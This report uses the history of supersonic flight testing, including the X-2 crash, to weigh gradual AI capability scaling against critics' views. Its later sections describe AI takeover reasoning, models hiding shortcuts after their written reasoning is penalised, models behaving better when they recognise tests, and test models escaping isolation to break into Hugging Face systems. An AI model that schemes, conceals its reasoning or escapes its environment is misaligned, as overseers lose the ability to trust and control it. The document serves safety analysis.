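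A NACA engineer had worked this out five years before Yeager's flight. William Phillips (1948), in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*, compared the roll rate with the natural frequencies at which an aircraft's nose swings up and down and from side to side. In the simplest case, with no weight in the wings and no damping, the motion depends on the sign of this product:

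(pitch frequency² − roll rate²) × (yaw frequency² − roll rate²)

If the product is negative, the nose diverges. Suppose the pitch frequency is 3 radians a second, the yaw frequency 1.5 and the roll rate 2:

(9 − 4) × (2.25 − 4) = −8.75

The aircraft is unstable because it is rolling faster than its natural frequency in yaw but slower than its natural frequency in pitch. It would be stable again if it rolled faster than both. Phillips compared this to a spinning shaft, which becomes unstable at a critical speed but can run smoothly above it.

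His analysis also showed that flying high, which protected the X-1 and X-1A from heavy loads, made inertia coupling more likely. At a given true speed, the same aileron movement produces roughly the same roll rate at any height, but thinner air weakens the springs. The frequencies vary with the square root of dynamic pressure, so cutting the dynamic pressure to a quarter halves them. Phillips calculated that a fast roll at Mach 0.8 in one existing transonic research aircraft would become unstable above 28,000 or 46,000 feet, depending on the aircraft's stability in pitch.

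### Why the warning had little effect

Phillips recommended fairly large and roughly equal stability in pitch and yaw for aircraft that had to roll quickly. In *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (1997), Richard Day writes that Phillips's paper became a "best seller" in the industry almost immediately, but he connects this interest with the accidents of the 1950s. He does not explain why designers had made so little use of the paper before then.

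The paper suggests some likely reasons. Phillips expected the divergence to be mild in rolls of up to 90 degrees and serious only in a complete roll, which nobody planned to make on a speed run. He also assumed a steady roll, and cautioned that his results might be less accurate for slow rolls in aircraft strongly affected by sideslip, in which the air meets the aircraft partly from one side. Yeager's aircraft had lost so much directional stability that it started rolling by itself, so an engineer who thought of inertia coupling as a problem for fighter pilots doing aerobatics could easily have missed the connection.

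Calculation was another obstacle. In 1948 engineers solved the equations of motion by hand, which Day describes as extremely slow. By the early 1950s electronic analog computers could solve them in real time.

The X-1A had milder trouble of the same kind on two high-altitude flights in 1954. Around the same time, the Douglas X-3 research jet also suffered violent inertia coupling, and the Air Force lost two F-100A fighters to it. NACA engineers then tested three different fins on an F-100A and found one that gave it satisfactory resistance to coupling. The remedy was the one Phillips had advised, more directional stability.

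### Apt's first flight in the X-2

Day, the NACA's project engineer for the X-2, built a simulator for it from an analog computer, a control stick and a screen. Before each flight, engineers entered the latest flight data and estimated how much stability the aircraft would lose at the next speed. The pilot could then try the controls at a speed he had not yet flown. The NASA test pilot William Dana writes in his foreword to Day's book that no test pilot had been able to do this before.

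The flight data came from brief control movements, and the pilots made none above Mach 2.4. They still flew faster, with Frank "Pete" Everest reaching Mach 2.53 in May 1956 and Mach 2.87 on 23 July. In a history published by NASA (2023), Richard Hallion writes that Day and his colleague Hubert Drake watched the falling stability curves anxiously and urged the Air Force to take smaller steps.

The Air Force had agreed to hand the X-2 to the NACA by 1 October, but it wanted to reach Mach 3 first. Everest had left for a staff job, so the Air Force chose Captain Milburn Apt as pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, Apt had 3,500 flying hours and had done extensive inertia coupling tests in an F-100C. He had spent several hours in the simulator, but he had never flown a rocket aircraft or even glided the X-2.

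On 27 September he flew an almost perfect climb. The rocket burned longer than expected, and he became the first person to exceed Mach 3, reaching Mach 3.2 at about 65,000 feet. Seconds after the fuel ran out, he began a left turn towards the lake bed.

Day and Reisert (1959) used data from the recorders to reconstruct what followed in *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane*. The turn raised the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to about 5 degrees, which reduced the aircraft's directional stability. The aircraft kept banking further left, so Apt applied right aileron. The ailerons also pulled the nose to the left, and the resulting sideslip rolled the aircraft left more strongly than the ailerons could roll it right. He could not use the rudder, which was locked for supersonic flight.

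Day expresses the balance between these effects as a ratio, with each term measured per degree of sideslip or aileron:

(yaw that corrects sideslip × roll from aileron) ÷ (roll from sideslip × yaw from aileron)

The aircraft rolls the way the pilot intends when this value is above 1, but eventually rolls the other way when it is below 1. Before the X-2's first powered flight, engineers had discovered this in the simulator, where attempts to bank at Mach 3 left the wings level or rolled the aircraft in the wrong direction.

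After about 17 seconds the roll rate passed the critical rate for inertia coupling in those conditions, 1.35 radians a second, or one turn every 4.7 seconds. Within another second the X-2 was in a supersonic spin. The motion knocked Apt unconscious. He came to, tried to recover the aircraft, and separated the nose capsule at about 40,000 feet, but could not get out before it hit the ground.

The dynamic pressure was about 840 pounds per square foot when the trouble began, nearly as high as in the DH 108's breakup, because the X-2's Mach 3 speed offset the thin air. But the X-2 did not break up in the air. According to Day, it came down in the desert without its nose and with minimal damage.

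### Whether the aircraft or the pilot had gone too far

The X-2 could fly straight at Mach 3.2. As Day's simulations had suggested, it stayed stable as long as its angle of attack was low. A smaller increase in speed would not have made the turn safe, because Everest had already flown well into the dangerous range at Mach 2.87. He survived by flying nearly straight until he had slowed to Mach 2.2.

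Day had told the pilots to keep the angle of attack low until they slowed to Mach 2.4. It is uncertain why Apt turned early. The extra thrust had carried him further from the lake than planned, and at about 2,100 mph, every ten seconds of waiting took him almost six miles further. Hallion suggests that a slow instrument may have misled him about his speed, since it showed Mach 3 for more than ten seconds, but even Mach 3 was far above the limit for a turn. Day adds that most pilots had expressed some distrust of the new simulator.

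In *At the High Speed Flight Station*, David Boslaugh, who joined the station a week after the crash, recalls Day saying that he had radioed "Don't turn yet!", too late to stop the pilot. Day does not mention the call in his own account.

Day doubted that inexperience should count as a cause, because Apt had flown the powered part of the flight exactly as planned. That is good evidence of Apt's flying skill, but he made the fatal decision after the engine stopped. The Air Force's historian of the programme, quoted by Hallion, thought Apt had needed at least one flight at low supersonic speed first. Such a flight would have taught him how quickly the X-2 slowed down and how far it could glide, both of which he had to judge on 27 September. The step was therefore too large for the pilot, although the aircraft could reach the speed.

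Apt's instructions were also unclear. The flight plan called for "the optimum maximum energy flight path", which was certain to take him past Mach 3 if it worked. But an official said afterwards that Apt had orders to make no special effort to go faster than before. After the crash, the NACA director's deputy sent Edwards a telegram asking what the phrase meant.

### Small steps in speed and large steps in stability

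Engineers could measure Apt's step in two ways:

- Beyond the X-2's previous top speed: 3.20 − 2.87 = Mach 0.33
- Beyond its last stability measurements: 3.20 − 2.40 = Mach 0.80

The increase in speed was about the same as the previous one. But since May, the X-2 had been flying further and further beyond the available data, because each fast flight raised the top speed without teaching engineers more about control. Under Walter Williams's 1946 plan, which called for complete data at each speed, the X-2 would have gone no faster than Mach 2.4 until a pilot had made the measurements.

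Even an accurately measured increase in speed can hide a much larger loss of stability. In simple supersonic theory, the effect of a fin at a given dynamic pressure is proportional to 1 ÷ √(M² − 1), where M is the Mach number. Between Mach 1.9 and 2.44, Yeager's last step in the X-1A, it falls by 27 percent. The front of the fuselage works against the fin, and its effect changes much less. Suppose the fin contributes 10 units of directional stability at Mach 1.9 and the fuselage takes away 6:

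- At Mach 1.9: 10 − 6 = 4
- At Mach 2.44: 7.3 − 6 = 1.3

The 10 and the 6 are invented, but they show how a 28 percent increase in speed could remove two-thirds of an aircraft's directional stability. The pilot might notice little until he turned or something disturbed the aircraft.

One could argue that the engineers knew the danger, and that both accidents came from ignoring their warnings. Bell had warned against exceeding Mach 2.3, and Yeager flew to Mach 2.44. Day and Reisert report that in the most pessimistic simulations of the X-2 between Mach 2.7 and 3.2, the aircraft was stable at an angle of attack of about 2 degrees and went out of control above 4 degrees. Apt reached 5 degrees. On this view, gradual testing worked because it gave a correct warning in time, but the Air Force overrode the warning to set records before a deadline.

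The reply is largely right about the decision to fly, but it overstates how firm the warning was. The predictions above Mach 2.4 were all extrapolated, and Hallion calls them dubious. Engineers obtained fuller wind-tunnel data, up to Mach 3.71, only after the crash. By those figures, the X-2 should have been unstable above Mach 3.1 even at a low angle of attack, yet it flew on for about 20 seconds before diverging. The forecasts correctly identified the kind of danger but not its exact boundary, which was a reason to approach that boundary more gradually. The Air Force instead relied on a pilot new to the aircraft to avoid crossing it.

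Engineers acted on a similar warning with the X-15, the rocket aircraft that followed. While planning its high-altitude flights, Day found in the simulator that the pilot would lose control on the way down if the automatic dampers failed. He traced the problem to the lower part of the tail fin. In October 1961 Robert Rushworth checked the prediction by flying the X-15 without that part, but only to Mach 4.3. Engineers then spent 11 months collecting more wind-tunnel data before they removed the part for the rest of the programme.

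## For and against small steps as a template for AI

Companies developing AI have to decide how much more capable each new system should be than the last, and how much to learn in between. They train large neural networks on huge amounts of data and cannot fully predict what a network will be able to do. A capability step is the increase in what a system can do from one model, or one stage of training or release, to the next. Supporters of small steps think developers can find and correct problems as capability grows, but critics think this will fail at the most important step.

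### Envelope expansion for AI

Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, bases his argument in *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023) directly on flight testing. Testers begin in what he calls the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design and the modelling most. A new aircraft taxis, then makes one short circuit and lands. Testers then work up to the limits of the design and use the results to set limits for ordinary pilots.

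He thinks developers should define an envelope for an AI system too, covering where people may use it and how it may behave. Software could enforce the limits, or at least warn the operators. Developers should test the system on realistic tasks, with people involved, and keep testing as the system and its surroundings change.

O'Connor acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. An AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, and if it keeps learning, its envelope may keep changing. The envelope also has more dimensions than an aircraft's. Testing five levels each of speed, altitude and load takes 5³, or 125, combinations. Ten quantities would take 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, so testers could try only a small sample.

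The comparison has another weakness, which he does not discuss. The testers he describes work up to limits that designers have already calculated, as Bell's designers had for the X-1's wing, but AI developers have no calculated figure for the capability at which their methods of control would fail.

Few others argue from aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows a table from civil aviation that sets lower acceptable probabilities for worse accidents. The other arguments below rest mainly on AI research, physics and space probes. The comparisons with the X-1, the DH 108 and the aircraft that followed them are this report's own.

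### Approximate continuity

The most detailed defence of gradual development is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each system and correct mistaken assumptions as they find them. They can prepare for the next few steps without having to protect people against arbitrarily powerful systems now.

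Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims:

1. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same measure of progress. A breakthrough on one part of the problem usually leaves other parts holding back the whole.
2. General capabilities have not tended to jump so far. One group predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation.
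3. Jumps on single tasks do happen, but performance almost never goes from chance to above 90 percent in one step. Two of the few examples they found followed increases in computation of about tenfold or more.
4. Specific proposals for how a future jump might happen are unconvincing. The best of them is a threshold effect, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks several abilities at once.

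The evidence that performance can be predicted is good for averages and weaker for particular abilities. Even for broad tests, predictions in another cited study were off by up to 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. At the reported fourfold yearly growth for the largest training runs, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

They also discuss the argument that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a test counts it as correct only if every part is right, and the model's chance of getting each part right is independent of the others:

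| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 70 percent | 3 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score jumps near the end. Shah and colleagues admit that this is only limited reassurance, because people often care about the whole answer, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them. The X-1's elevator likewise lost effectiveness steadily, but the pilot cared about whether the nose came up.

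Shah and colleagues can accept surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They also point out that a developer does not control every step. If outsiders find a much better way to use a model already on sale, its users suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

Their most important caveat is that growth can be smooth relative to the inputs and still be very fast in time. AI systems that do AI research increase one of the inputs. In a simple model that they discuss, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at this rate:

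Growth of A per year = k × A^γ

Here k is a constant. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If γ is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, although every step is the same size.

Nobody knows whether γ is above 1. It can be only if a ratio that measures the returns to research is also above 1. The best data, from computer chess, give a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates from other fields were mostly higher but too uncertain to show whether the ratio is above 1.

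### Gradual release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it now sees AI progress as continuous, so that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If powerful AI instead arrived in one leap, developers could only practise for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

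The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that this argument also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Robert Stanley of Bell also stood to gain from faster flights, and the X-1 did pass Mach 1.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the current form of the approach, which the company had just used to pause and then restore an internal model. OpenAI starts by limiting access to a model, monitors it closely, and keeps the ability to pause it or return to an earlier version. It still tests models before release, but believes no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

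Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to set itself a definite step. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that from October 2024 the company planned a full assessment each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that computation grows fourfold a year and that algorithms double its effect every eight months:

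4 × 2^(12 ÷ 8) = about 11 times a year

At that rate, a fourfold step takes about seven months. Anthropic first allowed three months for the later improvements, but found that its teams were testing frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be.

The version in force since July 2026 has no fixed step. Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The older rule resembled Walter Williams's fixed increments, while the new one leaves more to judgment, as Colonel Boyd's approach did.

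The policy also lists thresholds that require stronger protection. One is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress.

However, Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could deploy a model that was well short of the thresholds or had the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has declined to promise that it will meet the strictest standards whatever its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures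 that it has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

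### Five premises

Together, these positions amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Developers can keep each capability step small.
2. Trouble shows before it becomes catastrophic.
3. People can read the signs in time.
4. They can stop, or go back to an earlier system.
5. They can find a remedy before the next step.

Approximate continuity mainly supports the claim that steps can be small. It also gives some reason to expect early signs of trouble, but it does not show that anyone will understand those signs or be able to stop. OpenAI tries to address these gaps with monitoring and the power to pause, and Anthropic sets thresholds meant to ensure that protections are ready when a dangerous ability arrives.

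When Yeager lost elevator control in the X-1, every premise held except the first, because the step was much larger than his instrument showed. The second premise did not hold for the DH 108, which gave almost no warning.

### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known critics of gradual testing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and a page of the book's website, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that the people overseeing an AI system survive their mistakes only until it becomes able to overpower them. Developers have to align the system, or make its goals match their intentions, before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterwards. They cannot test the alignment under those later conditions, because a failed test would leave nobody to learn from it.

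Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to letting a co-worker, Bob, play dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The trial proves little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. Bob could behave differently as dictator of the country without any change in character, because he would have an option he lacked in the town.

A tiny increase in capability could create such an option. Suppose a system pursues a goal of its own. By some measure, cooperation is worth 10 to it, successful seizure of control 100, and a failed attempt nothing. If the system chooses whatever gives the best average result, it makes the attempt when:

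100 × chance of success > 10

The system cooperates when its chance of success is 9 percent and rebels when it is 11 percent. Developers could have made the step between those figures as small as they liked.

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore grant that steps will be small. They deny both that trouble must show before it is catastrophic and that people can stop or go back afterwards. Conitzer (2026) makes the second point separately in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Developers who plan to measure a system's abilities and shut it down once those abilities become dangerous may find that it can already prevent the shutdown.

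The biggest difference between flight testing and the case that worries the critics is that testers can try again after a fatal failure. After Geoffrey de Havilland died in a DH 108, other pilots could still look for the cause by flying another one. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI with space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories, but think AI research has neither.

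They also cite Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many fields. Small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, were the only signs that it would fail at speeds near that of light. The X-1's designers were better placed because they could copy the shape of a bullet. AI developers have no comparable example of a system that could have overpowered its overseers and proved safe.

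Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gives the main gradualist reply. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a continuous process as if it had only two states. He expects AI systems to pass human ability in different skills at different times, and the people defending against them to have AI tools too. He also expects many accidents of growing size long before any system could kill everyone. He thinks that if developers fail, it will be because they missed every one of many chances.

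Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below Barak's essay that the gap is between failures people can learn from and the case where "failure kills the observer". A method still has to work in both, even if the move from one to the other is gradual.

Barak's reply depends on how much the system values cooperation, as the example with the dictator's choice shows. A system that rebels at an 11 percent chance of success will fail about nine times in ten, and people will probably get a warning. But if cooperation is worth 95 to the system instead of 10, it will wait until its chance is above 95 percent, and its first attempt will probably succeed before its overseers have had any warning. Barak doubts that the calculation would work out neatly enough for no sign to appear before a takeover. He may be right about most systems, but the argument for small steps requires him to be right about the first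 system capable of taking over.

The two sides are also partly discussing different systems. Shah and colleagues plan for AI as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to future work. In case alignment fails, they would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. This second defence is good while the monitoring still works, but it does not cover the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

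Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a narrower criticism in its review of the book. The reviewer considers the thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. That is fair, but the gradualists also need to answer that question.

### Reassurance from weaker systems

A related objection is that developers may see small failures, fix them, and still draw the wrong lesson about a stronger system. If so, they cannot count on reading the warning signs in time, or on a fix found at one step still working at a later one.

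One commenter on Barak's essay describes a lower level of capability, above which systems with hidden aims can reliably conceal them, and a higher level, above which they can take control. Developers can study concealment only in systems below the lower level, but their methods have to work up to the higher one. The systems they catch may also be poor examples, because what made them easy to catch may make them different from those they miss.

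On an invented scale, the lower level might be 40 and the higher one 70. If each model is 5 points above the last, the five models from 45 to 65 will all seem to behave well. If developers halve the step, they will see 11 such models instead of five. The smaller steps would give them more reassurance but no more information about the danger.

Anthropic acknowledges in its scaling policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Flight testing has no equivalent problem, because although the X-1's trim changes could also mislead its engineers, the air behaved the same whether or not anyone was measuring it.

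Yudkowsky and Soares consider testing a weaker system by making it believe that it could seize control and seeing what it does. They object that a system weak enough to be fooled differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. A stronger system may also design its own successors, whose inner workings nobody has studied.

Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify each decision to deploy an AI system, and they expect the kind of evidence needed to change as systems become more capable. At first, a developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Later, the developer has to argue that controls would prevent one, then that the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, and finally that credible AI advisers consider it safe. If a system has been harmless only because it was unable to do harm, its record is therefore little evidence of how it will behave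 once it is able. They think arguments that advanced systems are trustworthy will probably need fundamental advances in research.

Barak replies that developers have to generalise only from each model to the next, which has slightly more ability and independence, and not from minor failures straight to a takeover. He argues that for the objection to succeed, a model would have to develop hidden aims, care only about taking over, identify with models that do not yet exist, and wait for them. It would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

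Wide use strengthens this reply. Suppose a hidden tendency appears in one session in a million. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of including an example, while 10 million sessions are almost certain to include one. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about capabilities, which a model's users may discover even if its developer does not. But someone has to recognise the example. If the tendency appears only when a system has a real chance of taking control, none of the 10 million sessions will contain it.

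Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Barak also concedes that developers might see failures and "explain away" what they mean. The warning from small steps would then have no effect, like Bell's warning about the X-1A.

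### Protection that falls behind

Some writers accept that capability may grow smoothly and still see no safety in it. Their concern is whether people can understand and control AI as fast as it improves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gap between the two:

Gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster, even without a sudden jump in either. This contradicts the premise that people can find a remedy before the next step.

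The formula is only a way to organise the question, since nobody can measure the two quantities on the same scale. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap does not prove control has failed, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. A constant gap may already be unsafe.

In the model of automated research, the first four doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If every new system needs six months of safety work, the work fits into the first three doublings but not the fourth. At that point the developers would have to skip some of the work, do it faster or delay the next system.

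*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, is a fairly hopeful version of this view. Its author thinks that aligning superintelligence may not be extremely hard and that language models have made some old worries less serious, but still guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the work is done and that researchers are not on track to finish in time.

Competition makes the schedule harder to change. Anthropic has not promised to pause alone because others would go ahead anyway, which resembles the Army's case for hurrying the X-1. One developer can keep its own steps small and well studied, but that does not slow the others.

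Gradualists reply that safety work can accelerate too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work of AI safety. If automated research speeds up both capability and safety, as much safety work might get done in three months as now gets done in a year.

There is some evidence for this. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system to do this and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Also, people can check fairly easily whether an attempt to get past a safeguard has worked, but they have no comparable check on whether a system has hidden aims.

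Relying on AI for safety work also raises again the question of whether the evidence can be trusted. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might one day produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be capable of manipulating it. The X-1's engineers had to correct for errors in their instruments, but they did not have to consider whether those errors were deliberate.

The other reply is to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk depends heavily on people's choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could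 keep up.

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop releasing models for a time, even under competition. It also suggests that Anthropic takes the problem of slow protection seriously. But a company that pauses general release can still train stronger models and use them in its own research, which could shorten the time to the next step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic recognised in October that rules on releasing dangerous models might need a companion policy on the pace of research.

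## What AI development so far shows about step size, warning and retreat

By December 2026, AI developers had released a long series of increasingly capable models. In July of that year, some of OpenAI's models caused a serious security incident during testing. Both the releases and the incident are relevant to the dispute over small steps, though much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

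### How large the steps have been

The X-1's engineers could express a step as a single number, the rise in Mach number, even if the pilot's instrument understated it. AI has no natural unit for a step. The nearest thing is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests. Its scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, scores 150.

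The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the recent rate, that was worth:

5 ÷ 14 × 12 = about 4.3 months of progress

The step was above the trend but not unprecedented. Thirteen models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, by margins of 0.3 to 6.6 points. The two largest steps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2024 o1-mini raised the record from 130 to 136.6, and in December o1 raised it to 142.7. Before then, the record had been rising by about 6 points a year. Within six months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, it had risen as much as it would have in two years at the earlier rate.

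This history only moderately supports Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity. A new training method produced two large steps rather than one enormous leap, and progress afterwards was fairly steady, but more than twice as fast as before. A developer who had scheduled safety work by the old trend would have had less than half the expected time to do it.

The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by late October the score had been revised to 169, a change more than half the size of November's record step. Comparisons between models are more certain than their separate ranges suggest. Bogaart and colleagues estimate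 a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about 3 points lower.

A single score also doesn't show which abilities have grown. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite its lower overall score.

The gap is wider on practical work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe giving models tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. There were 11 tasks, and each model had one attempt at each, with no human help and about as much background as a new employee. The researchers marked the results against the standard they expect of staff, so a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. A second round followed in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2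 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Model | Epoch index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | 65 percent |

The two newest models are roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about 5 points on the index without getting any better at this work, while Anthropic's gained 8 and improved a great deal. With so few tasks, a handful of good or bad attempts can change an average considerably. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, found a different winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model was weak at software engineering.

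Small improvements matter most when they cross a threshold. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. At a score of 65 percent, somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. The point at which people stop checking a model's work may therefore matter more for safety than a gain of several points on the index.

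The size of a step also depends on where a company starts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was 9 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, but Flash is a cheaper line. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison. It scored about 155 in February, which makes the step about 11 points, more than twice the record step of November. A model can therefore be a big step for the people who have to control it without setting a record. A public index also omits models that companies use only internally.

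To test whether steps are small enough, developers would have to forecast particular dangerous abilities before each training run, then publish the forecasts with the results, including those for internal models. Small forecasting errors over several generations of models would be good evidence for the gradualists. Repeated surprises in one ability, such as hacking, would count against them even if the overall score rose smoothly, so a better overall index would not settle the question.

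### Warnings that disappear when developers punish them

Training a model can change the signs that developers rely on to judge it, whereas judging an aircraft does not change its readings. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for cheating and other problems.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but part of it came from the model no longer mentioning shortcuts it still took. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise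 what a model writes in its reasoning.

Repeated correction can bias the evidence even if no model learns to conceal anything. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which 90 are visible and 10 hidden, and each round of safety work removes 60 percent of the visible ones:

- Visible faults after three rounds: 90 × 0.4³ = about 6
- Hidden faults after three rounds: 10

The developers have removed most of the faults, but nearly two-thirds of the remaining ones are invisible to them. Smaller steps give them more rounds of correction, so the model's visible record improves faster than the model itself.

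Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert behaviour, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But models often wrote that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief, models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not. The training probably helped, but some of the fall may have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests.

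Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a case the researcher Neel Nanda discusses in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model behaved well in safety tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the network associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This kind of check is promising because it does not depend on what the model writes.

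Both studies used models that score about 147 on Epoch's index, far below the current record. If more capable models recognise tests more easily, the problem has probably grown since. Developers could check by measuring the same kinds of misbehaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Good test results remain informative about ordinary use if the two rates stay close from one model to the next, but become less so if the gap widens.

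### The signs OpenAI missed

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", but there had been earlier warnings.

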